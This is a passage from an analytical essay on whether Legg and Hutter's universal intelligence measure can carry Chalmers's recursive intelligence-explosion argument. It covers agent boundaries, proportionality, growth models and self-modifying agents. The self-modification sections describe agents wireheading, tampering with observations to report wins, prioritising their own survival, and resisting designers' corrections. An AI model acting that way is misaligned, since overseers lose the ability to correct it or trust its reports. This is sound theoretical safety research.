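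Changes of this kind are fairly ordinary. Orseau and Ring mention people who update an agent's code to make it more efficient or to give it new sensors, and they note that AIXI could not predict such an update even in principle. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Legg co-wrote, considers a change that the agent itself sets off by acting on its surroundings, and concludes that the usual dualistic assumption cannot capture what the agent does afterwards.

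A defender of Υ can try to redescribe the technician's edit as the behavior of an environment that follows the rules of the game for two cycles and then awards every prize regardless of the agent's actions. C earns 0.25 in this environment, which matches what happened, and the environment is simple enough for a computer to simulate. Temporary damage fits this treatment well. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an environment that deletes an agent's program for one step if the agent chooses a certain action, and then restores it. As far as the agent's actions are concerned, this is an environment where they have no effect for one cycle.

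The redescription gets the total right by crediting it to the wrong program. The 0.25 counts towards the score of C, which is no longer running, and every other policy would receive the same prizes from cycle 3 onwards. The program "output 1" has become part of the environment. If the technician had installed a brilliant learner instead, it too would have become part of the environment, and the score would not have reflected its intelligence. A snapshot of the policy doesn't help, because π_h continues the original rule and still outputs 0 forever. A tester could copy the new code out of the machine and score it as a separate policy. That would give a sensible number, but the number can't be derived from C's policy or its history.

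Some edits cannot be redescribed at all. Suppose an engineer reads each program before the game begins and deletes any instruction to wait. Program B becomes "output 1" and earns the full prize of 1. Program C has no such instruction, so it is unchanged and earns nothing. To represent both results, an environment would have to give a reward of 1/2 in cycle 1 when B's original policy outputs 0, and no reward when C's policy outputs 0. The two histories are identical at that point, so no environment in the sum can treat the programs differently. One could write a separate environment for each program, but the tests for B and C would then differ.

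Leike and colleagues' experiment shows how easily this problem arises. Their agent walks around a small grid, loses 1 point per step, and receives 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points. The whisky sets the agent's exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 90 per cent, so it takes much longer to reach the gold.

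The whisky could perhaps be described as an environment that begins to override the agent's moves, but the share it must override depends on how often the agent already moves at random. One of the agents that Leike and colleagues trained made 20 per cent of its moves at random before drinking. To leave this agent with 10 per cent deliberate moves, the environment would have to override 87.5 per cent of its choices, since 80 per cent of the remaining 12.5 per cent is 10 per cent. For an agent that never explores, it would have to override 90 per cent. The whisky sets both agents to the same rate by changing a number in their programs. An environment outside the agent would have to be given the agent's original rate of random moves in advance, since a few moves are not enough to infer it.

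The redescription would also change what some agents learn, even though their movements can stay the same. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates how good each action would be if the agent followed the best possible policy afterwards. Leike and colleagues explain that such a learner still rates walking straight to the gold as the best course after a drink, even though it will hardly ever manage it. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, learns from how the agent actually behaves and finds that the whisky leads to poor results. If the environment overrode the moves instead, a Q-learner would record that it had chosen to go straight ahead and had ended up somewhere else. It could then learn to avoid the whisky.

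Edits to memory cause a related difficulty. A policy takes the entire history as its input, so Υ assumes the agent has a perfect record of everything it has seen and done. Orseau and Ring point out that in a real machine the environment may be able to alter this record. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sum can send misleading observations, but it cannot remove or replace one the agent has already received.

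### Rewrites that only add speed

Programmers often rewrite code to make it faster without changing its answers. Such a rewrite leaves the score unchanged because the environments in Υ wait for each action. Chalmers likewise does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. Legg and Hutter describe the search for algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computing resources as a key goal of AI, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence.

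In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers, Hutter examines how speed relates to intelligence by considering what happens when the agent, the environment or both speed up. If both run twice as fast, nothing changes between them. The inhabitants of a simulated society would not notice that the computer running it had become faster unless they looked at the world outside. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information per action and can make better-informed decisions, as long as it has time to process the information. Hutter concludes that an explosion in speed is not necessarily an explosion in intelligence.

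His second case shows how speed can affect Υ indirectly. A chess program that searches until its move is due will look further ahead on a faster computer and may choose a different move. If it does, its policy changes, and its score may change too. This requires something to set the deadline. Orseau and Ring describe such a scheme by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a program runs for a fixed time in each cycle, such as a hundredth of a second. If it has not produced an action by then, the system takes a default action.

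Suppose that the default action in the prize game is 0, and that a program meant to output 1 needs until cycle 3 to produce its first action. The system's actions are then 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, the same as B's, and it earns 0.25. A rewrite that made the program ready in cycle 1 would raise this to 1, but so would running the original program on a faster computer. The score now depends on the program, its computer and its deadline together, so a score for the program alone no longer means much.

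Without a deadline, Υ doesn't measure how quickly a series of improvements would happen. A machine that takes a year to design its successor may have the same score as one that takes a day, although at those rates a hundred generations would take a century and just over three months, respectively. Chalmers's argument contains the words "soon after", so part of its prediction depends on speed, which he, Legg and Hutter all exclude from intelligence.

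Hibbard notes that an agent might also modify its physical implementation to gain computing resources or to observe and act on more of the world, but that this implementation lies outside the standard framework. Legg and Hutter choose the set of possible actions and observations before the test begins. To score a robot that later fits itself with a camera, a tester would have to include the camera's signals in that set from the start.

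### Drawing a second boundary

Υ initially treats a successor like any other result of an agent's actions. Suppose that cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k) whenever a lever goes down. An agent that pulls the lever itself succeeds one time in four, so its expected total reward is 0.25. If it instead spends cycle 1 building a machine that will push the lever down in every later cycle, its total reward is 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 0.5. A policy that builds the machine therefore gets a higher value.

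The builder receives the whole 0.5, and the machine it built is part of the environment. The value would be the same whether the machine were a motor on a timer or a system far more intelligent than its builder. An agent that designed a highly intelligent successor would gain nothing in an environment where the successor's work brought the agent no reward. Υ therefore counts skill at building only when the result brings the agent reward, and it does not measure the intelligence of what the agent builds.

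To measure the successor's intelligence, the tester has to draw a second boundary, this time around the successor. The tester decides which signals count as the successor's observations, actions and rewards, and treats everything else, including the machine that built it, as its environment. The successor then has its own policy π′ and score Υ(π′). Because the scale is absolute, the tester can compare this score with the builder's. Whether a series of such scores would support the recursive step is a further question.

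The facts do not always determine where to draw the boundary. Suppose that program A, instead of replacing its own code before cycle 3, writes "output 1" onto a second computer, connects that computer to the game and switches itself off. The game still receives the actions 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. If the boundary encloses both computers, the system is still a single policy that earns 0.25. A boundary around only the second computer gives a new agent that would earn 1 if it started the game afresh. The first computer alone outputs two zeros, then stops, and earns nothing. Whether A has modified itself or built a successor depends on which boundary the tester chooses.

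People who study self-improvement often do not need to distinguish between an agent rewriting its own code and an agent building a successor. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement covers both. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) treat an agent's reasoning about its "potential successors" and its decisions about modifying itself as a single problem. An agent considering new code has to predict what that code will do, wherever it runs. Υ requires the distinction, because it cannot score anything until someone has specified where the agent ends and the environment begins. Orseau and Ring list the location of this boundary among the questions that cannot be posed in the traditional framework, and they expect the boundary to blur or disappear soon after an embedded agent starts interacting with its world.

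Whether an edit comes from outside the agent depends on where the tester draws the agent's boundary. The technician who replaced program C was part of its environment, but a tester could treat the technician and the computer as one agent. The replacement would then follow from that agent's own policy, and the one-policy argument would apply again. The same is true of a company whose engineers and AI systems work together on the next system. If all the machines in an intelligence explosion and everyone who helped build them were treated as one agent, that agent would have a single policy, whose Υ would be the same at the end of the explosion as at the beginning.

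## Whether the measure can carry the recursive step

Chalmers's argument avoids this difficulty because it compares separate systems, one generation at a time. A tester can draw a boundary around each finished system and give it a snapshot score, so nobody needs to score a machine halfway through a rewrite. If a machine changes its own code, the versions before and after can count as two systems. This doesn't settle whether Υ is the kind of quantity the argument can use.

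### Chalmers's condition

Chalmers states the argument precisely for any capacity, not only intelligence. A parameter G assigns every cognitive system a positive number. It measures a capacity if one system has a higher number than another exactly when it has more of that capacity. For every G there is a second parameter, G′, which measures the ability to create systems with G. G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x has the capacity to create. If G is programming ability, for example, G′(x) is the ability of the best programmer that x could build. A system has a capacity in this sense if it would succeed given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, so a machine that prints random characters doesn't have the capacity to write a brilliant program just because it might print one by luck.

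G "strictly tracks" another parameter H within a class of systems if, for any two members a and b with G(a) > G(b),

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

In other words, a system with 10 per cent more G has at least 10 per cent more H. G is self-amplifying, relative to a starting system x, if x can create a system with more G than it has, and G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from x. A system is downstream from x if a chain of creations leads from x to it, with G rising at every link.

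Suppose that humans have a G of 100 and that the best system they can create has a G of 110, so the human G′ is 110. That system has 1.1 times the human G, so by strict tracking its G′ is at least 1.1 times the human G′, or 121. It builds a system with a G of 121, which can build one with 133.1, and after 49 generations G has passed 10,000.

All of this depends on the claim that G strictly tracks G′. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on it.

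The same reply reports a parody that shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences imagined a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Because training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, yet few people expect such an explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. If so, the reasoning works only for capacities that satisfy the thesis, and each candidate for G needs its own evidence that it does.

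Chalmers makes the condition easier to meet. Strict tracking only has to hold within some type of system that people can build and that can keep building systems of its own type, rather than among all possible systems. It also only has to hold until superintelligence is reached. If that requires a hundredfold increase in G, 49 generations that each increase G by 10 per cent are enough.

### Writing programs as one environment among many

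Υ gives every system a number, so it can stand in for G. But its definition doesn't mention what an agent can create, and design ability can affect the score only through environments that reward it.

Such environments exist. In one, the possible actions are 0, 1 and "stop". The agent writes a program in 0s and 1s, ending with "stop". The environment then runs this program as an agent in ten short games, with a limit on computing time so the run always finishes, and reports the result as an observation. For the nth program, the agent receives a reward equal to the program's average score in the games multiplied by 2^(−n), which keeps the total reward within 1. A computer could simulate this, so the environment belongs to Legg and Hutter's set.

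Suppose that the environment's complexity is 100 bits. This is generously low, since the description has to cover both the games and the machinery for running programs, and 100 bits is only about a dozen typed characters. The environment's weight is then 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). An agent that went from total failure to total success at writing programs would gain only that much Υ. It could gain as much by raising its expected reward in a 20-bit environment by less than one part in 10²⁴.

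Many other environments also test program-writing, but if the shortest description of each one begins with the same 90-bit routine for running and scoring programs, their combined weight is at most 2^(−90), or about 8 × 10^(−28). *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the bias towards simple environments more generally. It argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

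With weights this small, G′ does not strictly track Υ among policies in general. Two agents could behave alike nearly everywhere, except that one writes excellent programs, while the other gives up whenever it has to write one but does very slightly better in the coin game. The second agent would have the higher Υ and a much lower G′.

A tester could raise the weight by choosing another reference machine. Υ depends on this choice, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter stress in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). On a machine with a built-in command for running and scoring programs, the description might take 2 bits, giving the environment a weight of a quarter. But a high score would then reflect ability at design only because the tester had built G′ into the measure.

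A better defence of Υ is that a parameter can track something it doesn't contain. People's height tracks their shoe size fairly well, although neither measurement includes the other. To get a high Υ, an agent has to infer rules from little evidence, plan several steps ahead and recover from mistakes, rather than rely on a few memorized tricks. People use the same skills to design programs. The agent that gives up on programming is a contrived example, and Chalmers needs strict tracking only within some type of system that people might build.

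Chalmers himself qualifies this defence, warning that abilities which go together in humans need not go together in artificial systems and calling the extent of the correlation an open question. In working AI systems, performance at tasks and the ability to make further improvements can diverge. Strict tracking also requires more than correlation. Suppose a better score always came with better design, but a 10 per cent gain in one generation led to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The correlation would be perfect, but the gains together would amount to only about 21 per cent.

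Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality comes from comparing Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average human. He suggests that a relatively small difference in their design capacity led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example is about design capacity, not intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. Replacing "intelligence" with "design capacity" throughout doesn't make the example work, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. The example also comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak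 evidence about later generations.

In the terms used here, Thorstad objects that the example shows a difference in G′ but does not measure G. Υ would at least let a tester measure the two separately. An agent's score in the program-writing environment is a rough measure of its G′, and its reward there supplies the motivation that Chalmers's definition of a capacity requires. The tester could compare these scores with Υ across a range of systems to see whether they rose in proportion. The proportionality thesis would then be an empirical claim about those systems, which is how Chalmers treats it.

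### Paying an agent for its successor's score

The ten games are an arbitrary choice. A more direct test would set the agent's reward for a successor program π′ to Υ(π′), the successor's own universal intelligence. Its G′ would be the best possible reward.

This environment is not in Legg and Hutter's set, because every environment in the set has probabilities that a computer could calculate, and no computer can calculate Υ for every program it is given. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows that, in a variant of the measure that also allows punishments, even a method for finding whether a score is positive or negative would solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

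The set includes an environment whose reward is a computable estimate of Υ. The estimate could be the successor's average reward over a random sample of environments, as in Legg and Veness. A successor could then get a high average by doing well in the sampled environments without being very intelligent. For instance, if the sample were the ten games above, a program that had memorized good play in those games would get nearly the maximum reward despite having a very low Υ.

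A larger sample makes this harder and barely lengthens the environment's description, since the instruction "use a trillion samples" is only a few bits longer than "use ten". The measure does not penalize the extra computation inside the environment. The estimate can therefore come very close to Υ, although nobody can tell in general how close it is at any stage. This makes the ban on exact rewards a fairly minor obstacle. The test's tiny weight is a more serious one, and it would remain even if the estimate were perfect.

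### A ceiling on the scale

If strict tracking continues without end, each generation multiplies G by the same ratio or more, so G eventually passes any finite number. But Υ can never exceed 1, because the total reward in each environment is at most 1 and the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. If a system starts at 0.2 and each generation gains 10 per cent, the 16th successor scores about 0.92, and the 17th would have to score about 1.01, which is above the maximum.

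Another version of the scale leaves even less room for improvement. Leike and Hutter call it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. Since the maximum score is 1, no system can then be more than twice as intelligent as the random agent, and only seven successive gains of 10 per cent fit between that agent and the maximum.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised a version of this problem in his commentary on Chalmers's paper, objecting that ever smaller increases may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had already stipulated an increase of at least δ in every generation. This answers the charge that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. But if Υ is the measure, no series of systems can keep increasing by δ, so the premise that there will always be another such successor is false for mathematical reasons alone.

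In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter illustrates the ceiling with tic-tac-toe and chess. Two tic-tac-toe players who make no mistakes always draw, so more intelligence would not improve either player's results against the other. Chess leaves much more room for improvement, but it is also finite and has a best possible way to play. If the whole world resembled these games, very intelligent machines might have little left to gain.

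One response is to use Hutter's rescaled measure, 1/(1 − I), which has no upper limit when I is a score between 0 and 1. It turns 0.2 into 1.25, 0.9 into 10 and 0.99 into 100. For Υ, I has to be a system's share of AIXI's score, because AIXI scores less than 1 and the rescaled measure would otherwise still have an upper limit. AIXI falls short of 1 because no agent can win every prize both in a game that rewards action 1 and in its mirror image, which rewards action 0, when it doesn't know at the start which one it is playing.

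The new scale rises as the share of attainable reward that a system fails to get falls. A hundredfold increase from 1.25 to 125 means that this share has dropped from 80 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Ord gives a similar example, comparing a system's reliability with the average time between its failures. If a system succeeds at each attempt with probability I, it makes 1/(1 − I) attempts on average up to and including its first failure. As reliability approaches 100 per cent, this number goes to infinity, even though the only change in the system is that it stops making mistakes at tasks of that kind.

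So the same series of machines can explode on one scale and level off on another. Chalmers makes the general point that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as a logarithm. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit intuitive judgments well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to. It is hard to say which of the two scales passes this test. People may judge a system that misses 0.8 per cent of the available reward to be more intelligent than one that misses 10 per cent, but intuition hardly settles whether it is 10 per cent more intelligent or twelve times as intelligent.

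Hutter also replies that tiny differences on a bounded scale may matter greatly. The program-writing environment supports him, since a difference of 8 × 10^(−31) in Υ might separate a machine that can design its successor from one that cannot. But this defence weakens the recursive argument. If tiny differences in score can have enormous effects, the size of a difference no longer indicates how much has changed, which is what Chalmers's δ was supposed to measure.

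Chalmers's allowance for a finite number of generations is more helpful. The argument requires only enough room above the human score for superintelligence, and whether Υ leaves enough depends on what that score is. If superintelligence means a hundred times the human score, humans must score 0.01 or less. Under Chalmers's original definition, superintelligence is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If a mouse scores 0.1 and the human 0.2, an equal step leads to 0.3, well below the maximum of 1. If the human scores 0.6, an equal step leads to 1.1, which is above the maximum. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because nobody can calculate the scores.

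Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by not using the Legg–Hutter score literally. They ask only that superintelligence score significantly higher than human-level AI. To count as superintelligent, a system must at a minimum reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. This threshold could lie well below the scale's ceiling. Υ can therefore represent superintelligence, but it may not be able to represent machines that are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people.

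### What is supposed to grow

The argument doesn't have to use Υ as G. In Chalmers's version without a notion of intelligence, G might be programming ability and H some other ability that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. G has to be self-amplifying, but H only has to reach any given level once G is high enough. If a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, and G grows by 10 per cent per generation, then 73 generations are enough, instead of the 49 needed if H grew in proportion to G.

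Υ seems better suited to the role of H. It would measure the machines' general ability while a different quantity, G, drove the process. Υ could be bounded, as long as G was high enough to bring it up to the level of interest, and it would no longer need to give much weight to design ability. But someone still has to find a measurable quantity to serve as G, one that grows in proportion to the ability to create more of it.

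Thorstad doubts that any suitable quantity will keep growing fast enough. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but disputes that it will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude beyond people. One reason is that good ideas tend to become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling regularly from 1971 to 2014 only because increased research spending offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that this pattern comes from the problems, not the researchers, so it would affect artificial researchers too. A single bottleneck can also limit a whole process. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of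 an algorithm's running time became instantaneous, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. Energy, capital and the laws of physics impose further limits.

These points count against unlimited growth, but they are less decisive about the next several generations. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, because more contributors can work in parallel and use one another's results. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between the rising difficulty and the growing combined effort, and consider the difference in their rates hard to measure early on.

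One of Thorstad's objections depends on the choice of measure. Chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, and Thorstad asks what notion of intelligence could make this true. He points to evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction.

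Ord shows why the chess evidence is ambiguous. Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies strength by ten, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in strength. Ord sees no agreement about which scale is the natural one, so whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale chosen. This doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because if every doubling of computing power added 50 points, strength would grow by only a third each time, which is still less than proportional.

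For universal intelligence, the evidence leans towards Thorstad's view. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approximate AIXI more and more closely as computing power grows, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence. They estimate that the effective computing power behind AI, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Even at that rate, Υ could grow slowly.

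Ord's paper, published by the research organization Forethought, examines several mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, and the growing quantity differs from one model to another. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, AI can do research as well as a human, and A is its computational efficiency. If C is the amount of computing hardware, the total amount of AI labour is L = C × A. Progress then follows

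dA/dt = k L^λ A^(1−β),

where λ is 1 or less because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, and β is positive because new ideas become harder to find. Substituting C × A for L gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β. With a fixed amount of hardware, A goes to infinity in a finite time if λ is greater than β. For example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 give an exponent of 1.3 and an explosion, while λ = 0.8 and β = 1 give 0.8 and growth that is slower than exponential. Thorstad's worry about ideas therefore has a place in the model, as the size of β.

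In this model, the amount of research labour explodes. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on increasing their intelligence. In an older model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the growing quantity is computing speed. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI systems that keep shortening the time it takes to train the next generation.

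Υ may stay the same throughout this growth because it ignores how much computation an agent needs, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) also notes. If a system became a million times more efficient but gave the same answers, the results of Davidson and colleagues' model would change dramatically, but the system's Υ would not.

Conversely, if A stood for Υ, no explosion in the mathematical sense could happen. Ord proves that a process with distinct generations reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generations take a finite total time and A grows without limit. Υ cannot grow without limit, however fast the generations become. The rescaled score 1/(1 − I) can, but then, as with time between failures, reaching infinity might mean only that a system had become perfect at one set of tasks. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency, saying that even with unlimited effective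 computing power, current kinds of AI might not excel at tasks whose results are hard to check automatically.

Two recent papers define quantities that are closer to G′. *From Grind to Grasp* treats producing a better system as the task to assess. It defines "recursive gain" as positive when a system helps build a successor that is better at making improvements, either because the successor needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size or because it achieves more with the same resources and information. Self-improvement counts as recursive if such gains continue along a sequence of systems. Unlike G′, this quantity accounts for the resources used. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research operation, including the processes that train and test new systems, and the variable that grows is the operation's capability at AI research. The paper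 calls this variable a "local coordinate" and denies that it is a universal measure of intelligence. Neither paper's quantity provides the comparison between a chess program, a chatbot and a person that Legg and Hutter wanted, but both are much more closely connected to the next step of self-improvement.

### Which obstacles come from the boundary

Most of the problems with using Υ as G come from choices other than placing the agent outside its environment. Program-writing counts for little because Υ gives simple environments more weight. Υ has a ceiling because the total reward in each environment is limited, and it is uncomputable because it uses Kolmogorov complexity and covers every computable environment. A measure that placed agents inside their worlds but kept these choices would have the same problems. A dualistic measure that gave more weight to programming tasks could avoid the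 first problem. Thorstad's doubts about growth concern the problems that researchers face, and no choice of measure can remove them.

The boundary between agent and environment has more to do with the neglect of efficiency, because computation outside the environment uses up nothing the agent might need. A dualistic measure with a deadline for each action could still reflect some gains in efficiency, although Υ does not.

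The boundary does create a problem when agents build from their own code. A machine that builds its successor will probably start from an existing system, perhaps itself. The program-writing environment can give an agent a program to improve, but it has to give every agent the same program, so at most one agent would be working on its own code. A tester could instead give each agent a copy of its own code, but then the agents would be taking different tests. One might score higher because it was the better designer, or because its code was easier to improve. Chalmers's G′ includes both advantages, since it concerns what a system can create by whatever means it has. No single environment in Legg and Hutter's set can give every agent access to its own code, so none can test this part of G′ fairly.

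## Self-modification as a choice the agent makes

The smallest repair to the dualistic framework gives agents access to their own code by enlarging their set of actions, leaving the environment unchanged. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter give each action two parts. One goes to the environment, like a guess in the coin game, and the other determines what the agent will be like in the next cycle. Nothing outside the agent can read or alter its code, so the agent chooses every change to it.

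### Choosing a policy or a goal

In the policy-modification model, an action is a pair (ă, p), where ă is an ordinary action in the world and p is the name of the policy that chooses the next pair. An agent that names its current policy every time never modifies itself. Computer programs are a natural choice of names, but some policies will lack a name because there are always more policies than names.

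The model covers more than an agent editing a file. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

In the utility-modification model, the agent chooses its next goal instead. A utility function u replaces rewards and gives every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers over time, discounting later ones by a constant factor γ. An action is a pair (ă, u′), and the agent pursues u′ from the next cycle on. In principle, this model allows as many kinds of behavior as the first, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise.

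Both models exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it modify itself in any way at any time. Everitt, Filan and colleagues do this on purpose, because an agent that declines to harm itself with that much freedom will also decline with less. They also keep much of the old boundary between agent and environment by assuming "modification-independence", which means that the agent's utility and predictions depend on what it does and observes in the world, and never on which code or goal it has installed.

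Υ still applies here too, since every self-modifying policy has an ordinary counterpart with the same score. But the agent can now weigh a change before making it.

### Three ways to value the future

To weigh a change, an agent needs a goal by which to judge later events and an assumption about who will be acting then. Everitt, Filan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Goal that judges later events | Policy that it expects to act later |
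|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Either |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have by then |

A variant of the prize game separates them. From cycle 2 on, cycle k pays 2^(−k) for action 1 and nothing for action 0, so the later prizes add up to 0.5. The agent starts with the goal of winning prizes. In cycle 1, and only then, it has three options:

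- "Keep" pays 0.3 and leaves the goal alone.
- "Swap" pays 0.4 and installs a goal that still counts this payment but afterwards treats every 0 as if it had won the prize.
- "Satisfy" pays nothing and installs a goal that counts every cycle as a full prize, whatever happens. The agent then has no reason to play well, and it happens to output 0 forever.

The three agents value these options as follows:

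| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Swap | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Satisfy | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent chooses "satisfy" because it will score 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 under the new goal. The ignorant agent chooses "swap" because it gets the larger payment and wrongly expects to keep playing 1. Only the realistic agent keeps its goal. The last column also gives the prizes each option actually brings, which are nothing for the hedonistic agent's choice and 0.4 for the ignorant agent's.

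Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, installing a goal that is always fully satisfied is an optimal choice after every history. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1. It then has no reason to play chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving and keeping the new goal.

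The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification as such. If "swap" and "keep" both yielded 0.3, it would value them equally and might pick either. It can therefore damage itself by accident.

If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, the theorem guarantees that every policy it later installs chooses actions that are just as good by the original goal. The proof works forward one cycle at a time. Installing a policy that acted worse after some possible observation would lower expected utility. The agent could have taken the same action in the world and kept its old policy, so an optimal policy would not make the change. This step requires that the agent can combine any action with any policy, which the prize game above does not allow. If "swap" paid more than 0.8, even the realistic agent would take the money and accept the worse goal.

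The guarantee applies only to histories that can arise, so a replacement may contain terrible instructions for situations the agent will never meet. The theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with what it observes. The realistic chess player has no reason to change its goal, but it might alter the chess program to report wins.

How a real system learns determines which of these agents it resembles. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions for the theorem: the agent must use a model to judge future events by its current goal, it must predict how a change will affect its later policy, and its goal must not favor the change. Algorithms that learn without a model of the environment fail the first condition. Q-learning fails the second, as the whisky experiment illustrated. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly distinguishes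 agents that consider a future change in their reward function from agents that ignore it. Under the paper's assumptions, the only thing the first kind could want to do with its reward function is preserve it.

A simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows the same tendency in an agent that can create a successor with different values. The agent gets 2 points for each new petrol car and 1 for each new electric car. It avoids creating any successor whose reward function would be materially different from its own.

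"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the agent's present goal, and its designers may disagree. If they specified the goal badly, a realistic agent will resist their corrections. If they wanted its goal to change as it learned more about human values, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore at random, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

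### Hibbard's condition of strict gain

Hibbard had already proved a related proposition in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent, π*, also selects an action and a next policy together, taking the pair with the highest value. He proved that π* always selects itself as the next policy if the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

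The proof is by contradiction. If switching to some other policy π′ were strictly better, π′ would have to do strictly better than π* after some observation. But π* picks the best available pair after every history, and the available pairs include any that π′ would pick, so π′ cannot do better than π* after that observation.

Requiring a strict gain prevents the agent from switching endlessly between programs that choose equally good actions, as it could if it broke ties at random. Hibbard sees no reason to spend effort on a change that brings no improvement, so π* stays as it is whenever staying is among the best options. The use of "greater than" instead of "at least as great" comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

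Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping a good policy and installing a disastrous one, so only the tie-break rule, which forbids changes without strict gain, stops it from switching. Without that rule it may install the disastrous policy, whereas a realistic agent would still make only harmless changes. The 2016 theorem is the stronger safeguard because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

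An ideal planner can also gain from a rewrite if either of the other two conditions fails. Consider an agent that divides the value of a reward by 1 + k if the reward is k cycles away. It can choose a reward of 1 unit in 10 cycles or 1.5 units in 11. Today these are worth 1/11, or about 0.09, and 1.5/12, or about 0.13, so it prefers to wait for the larger reward. Ten cycles later they will be worth 1 and 0.75, and it will take the smaller one. Judged by its current preferences, it would do better to rewrite them now so that it will still wait. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes this kind of rewrite. It argues that a goal that emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting the future are. A constant discount factor avoids the problem, and so does Legg and Hutter's plain sum of rewards.

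The same paper notes that an agent might change its goals to influence how other agents behave, which works only if they can find out about the change. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that would otherwise take both boxes could rewrite itself to take only one before the predictor reads its code, and get $1 million instead of $1,000. Modification-independence rules out this case. Environments that have access to the agent's code, as the predictor does here, need a different framework.

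### Why a perfect planner has no use for a rewrite

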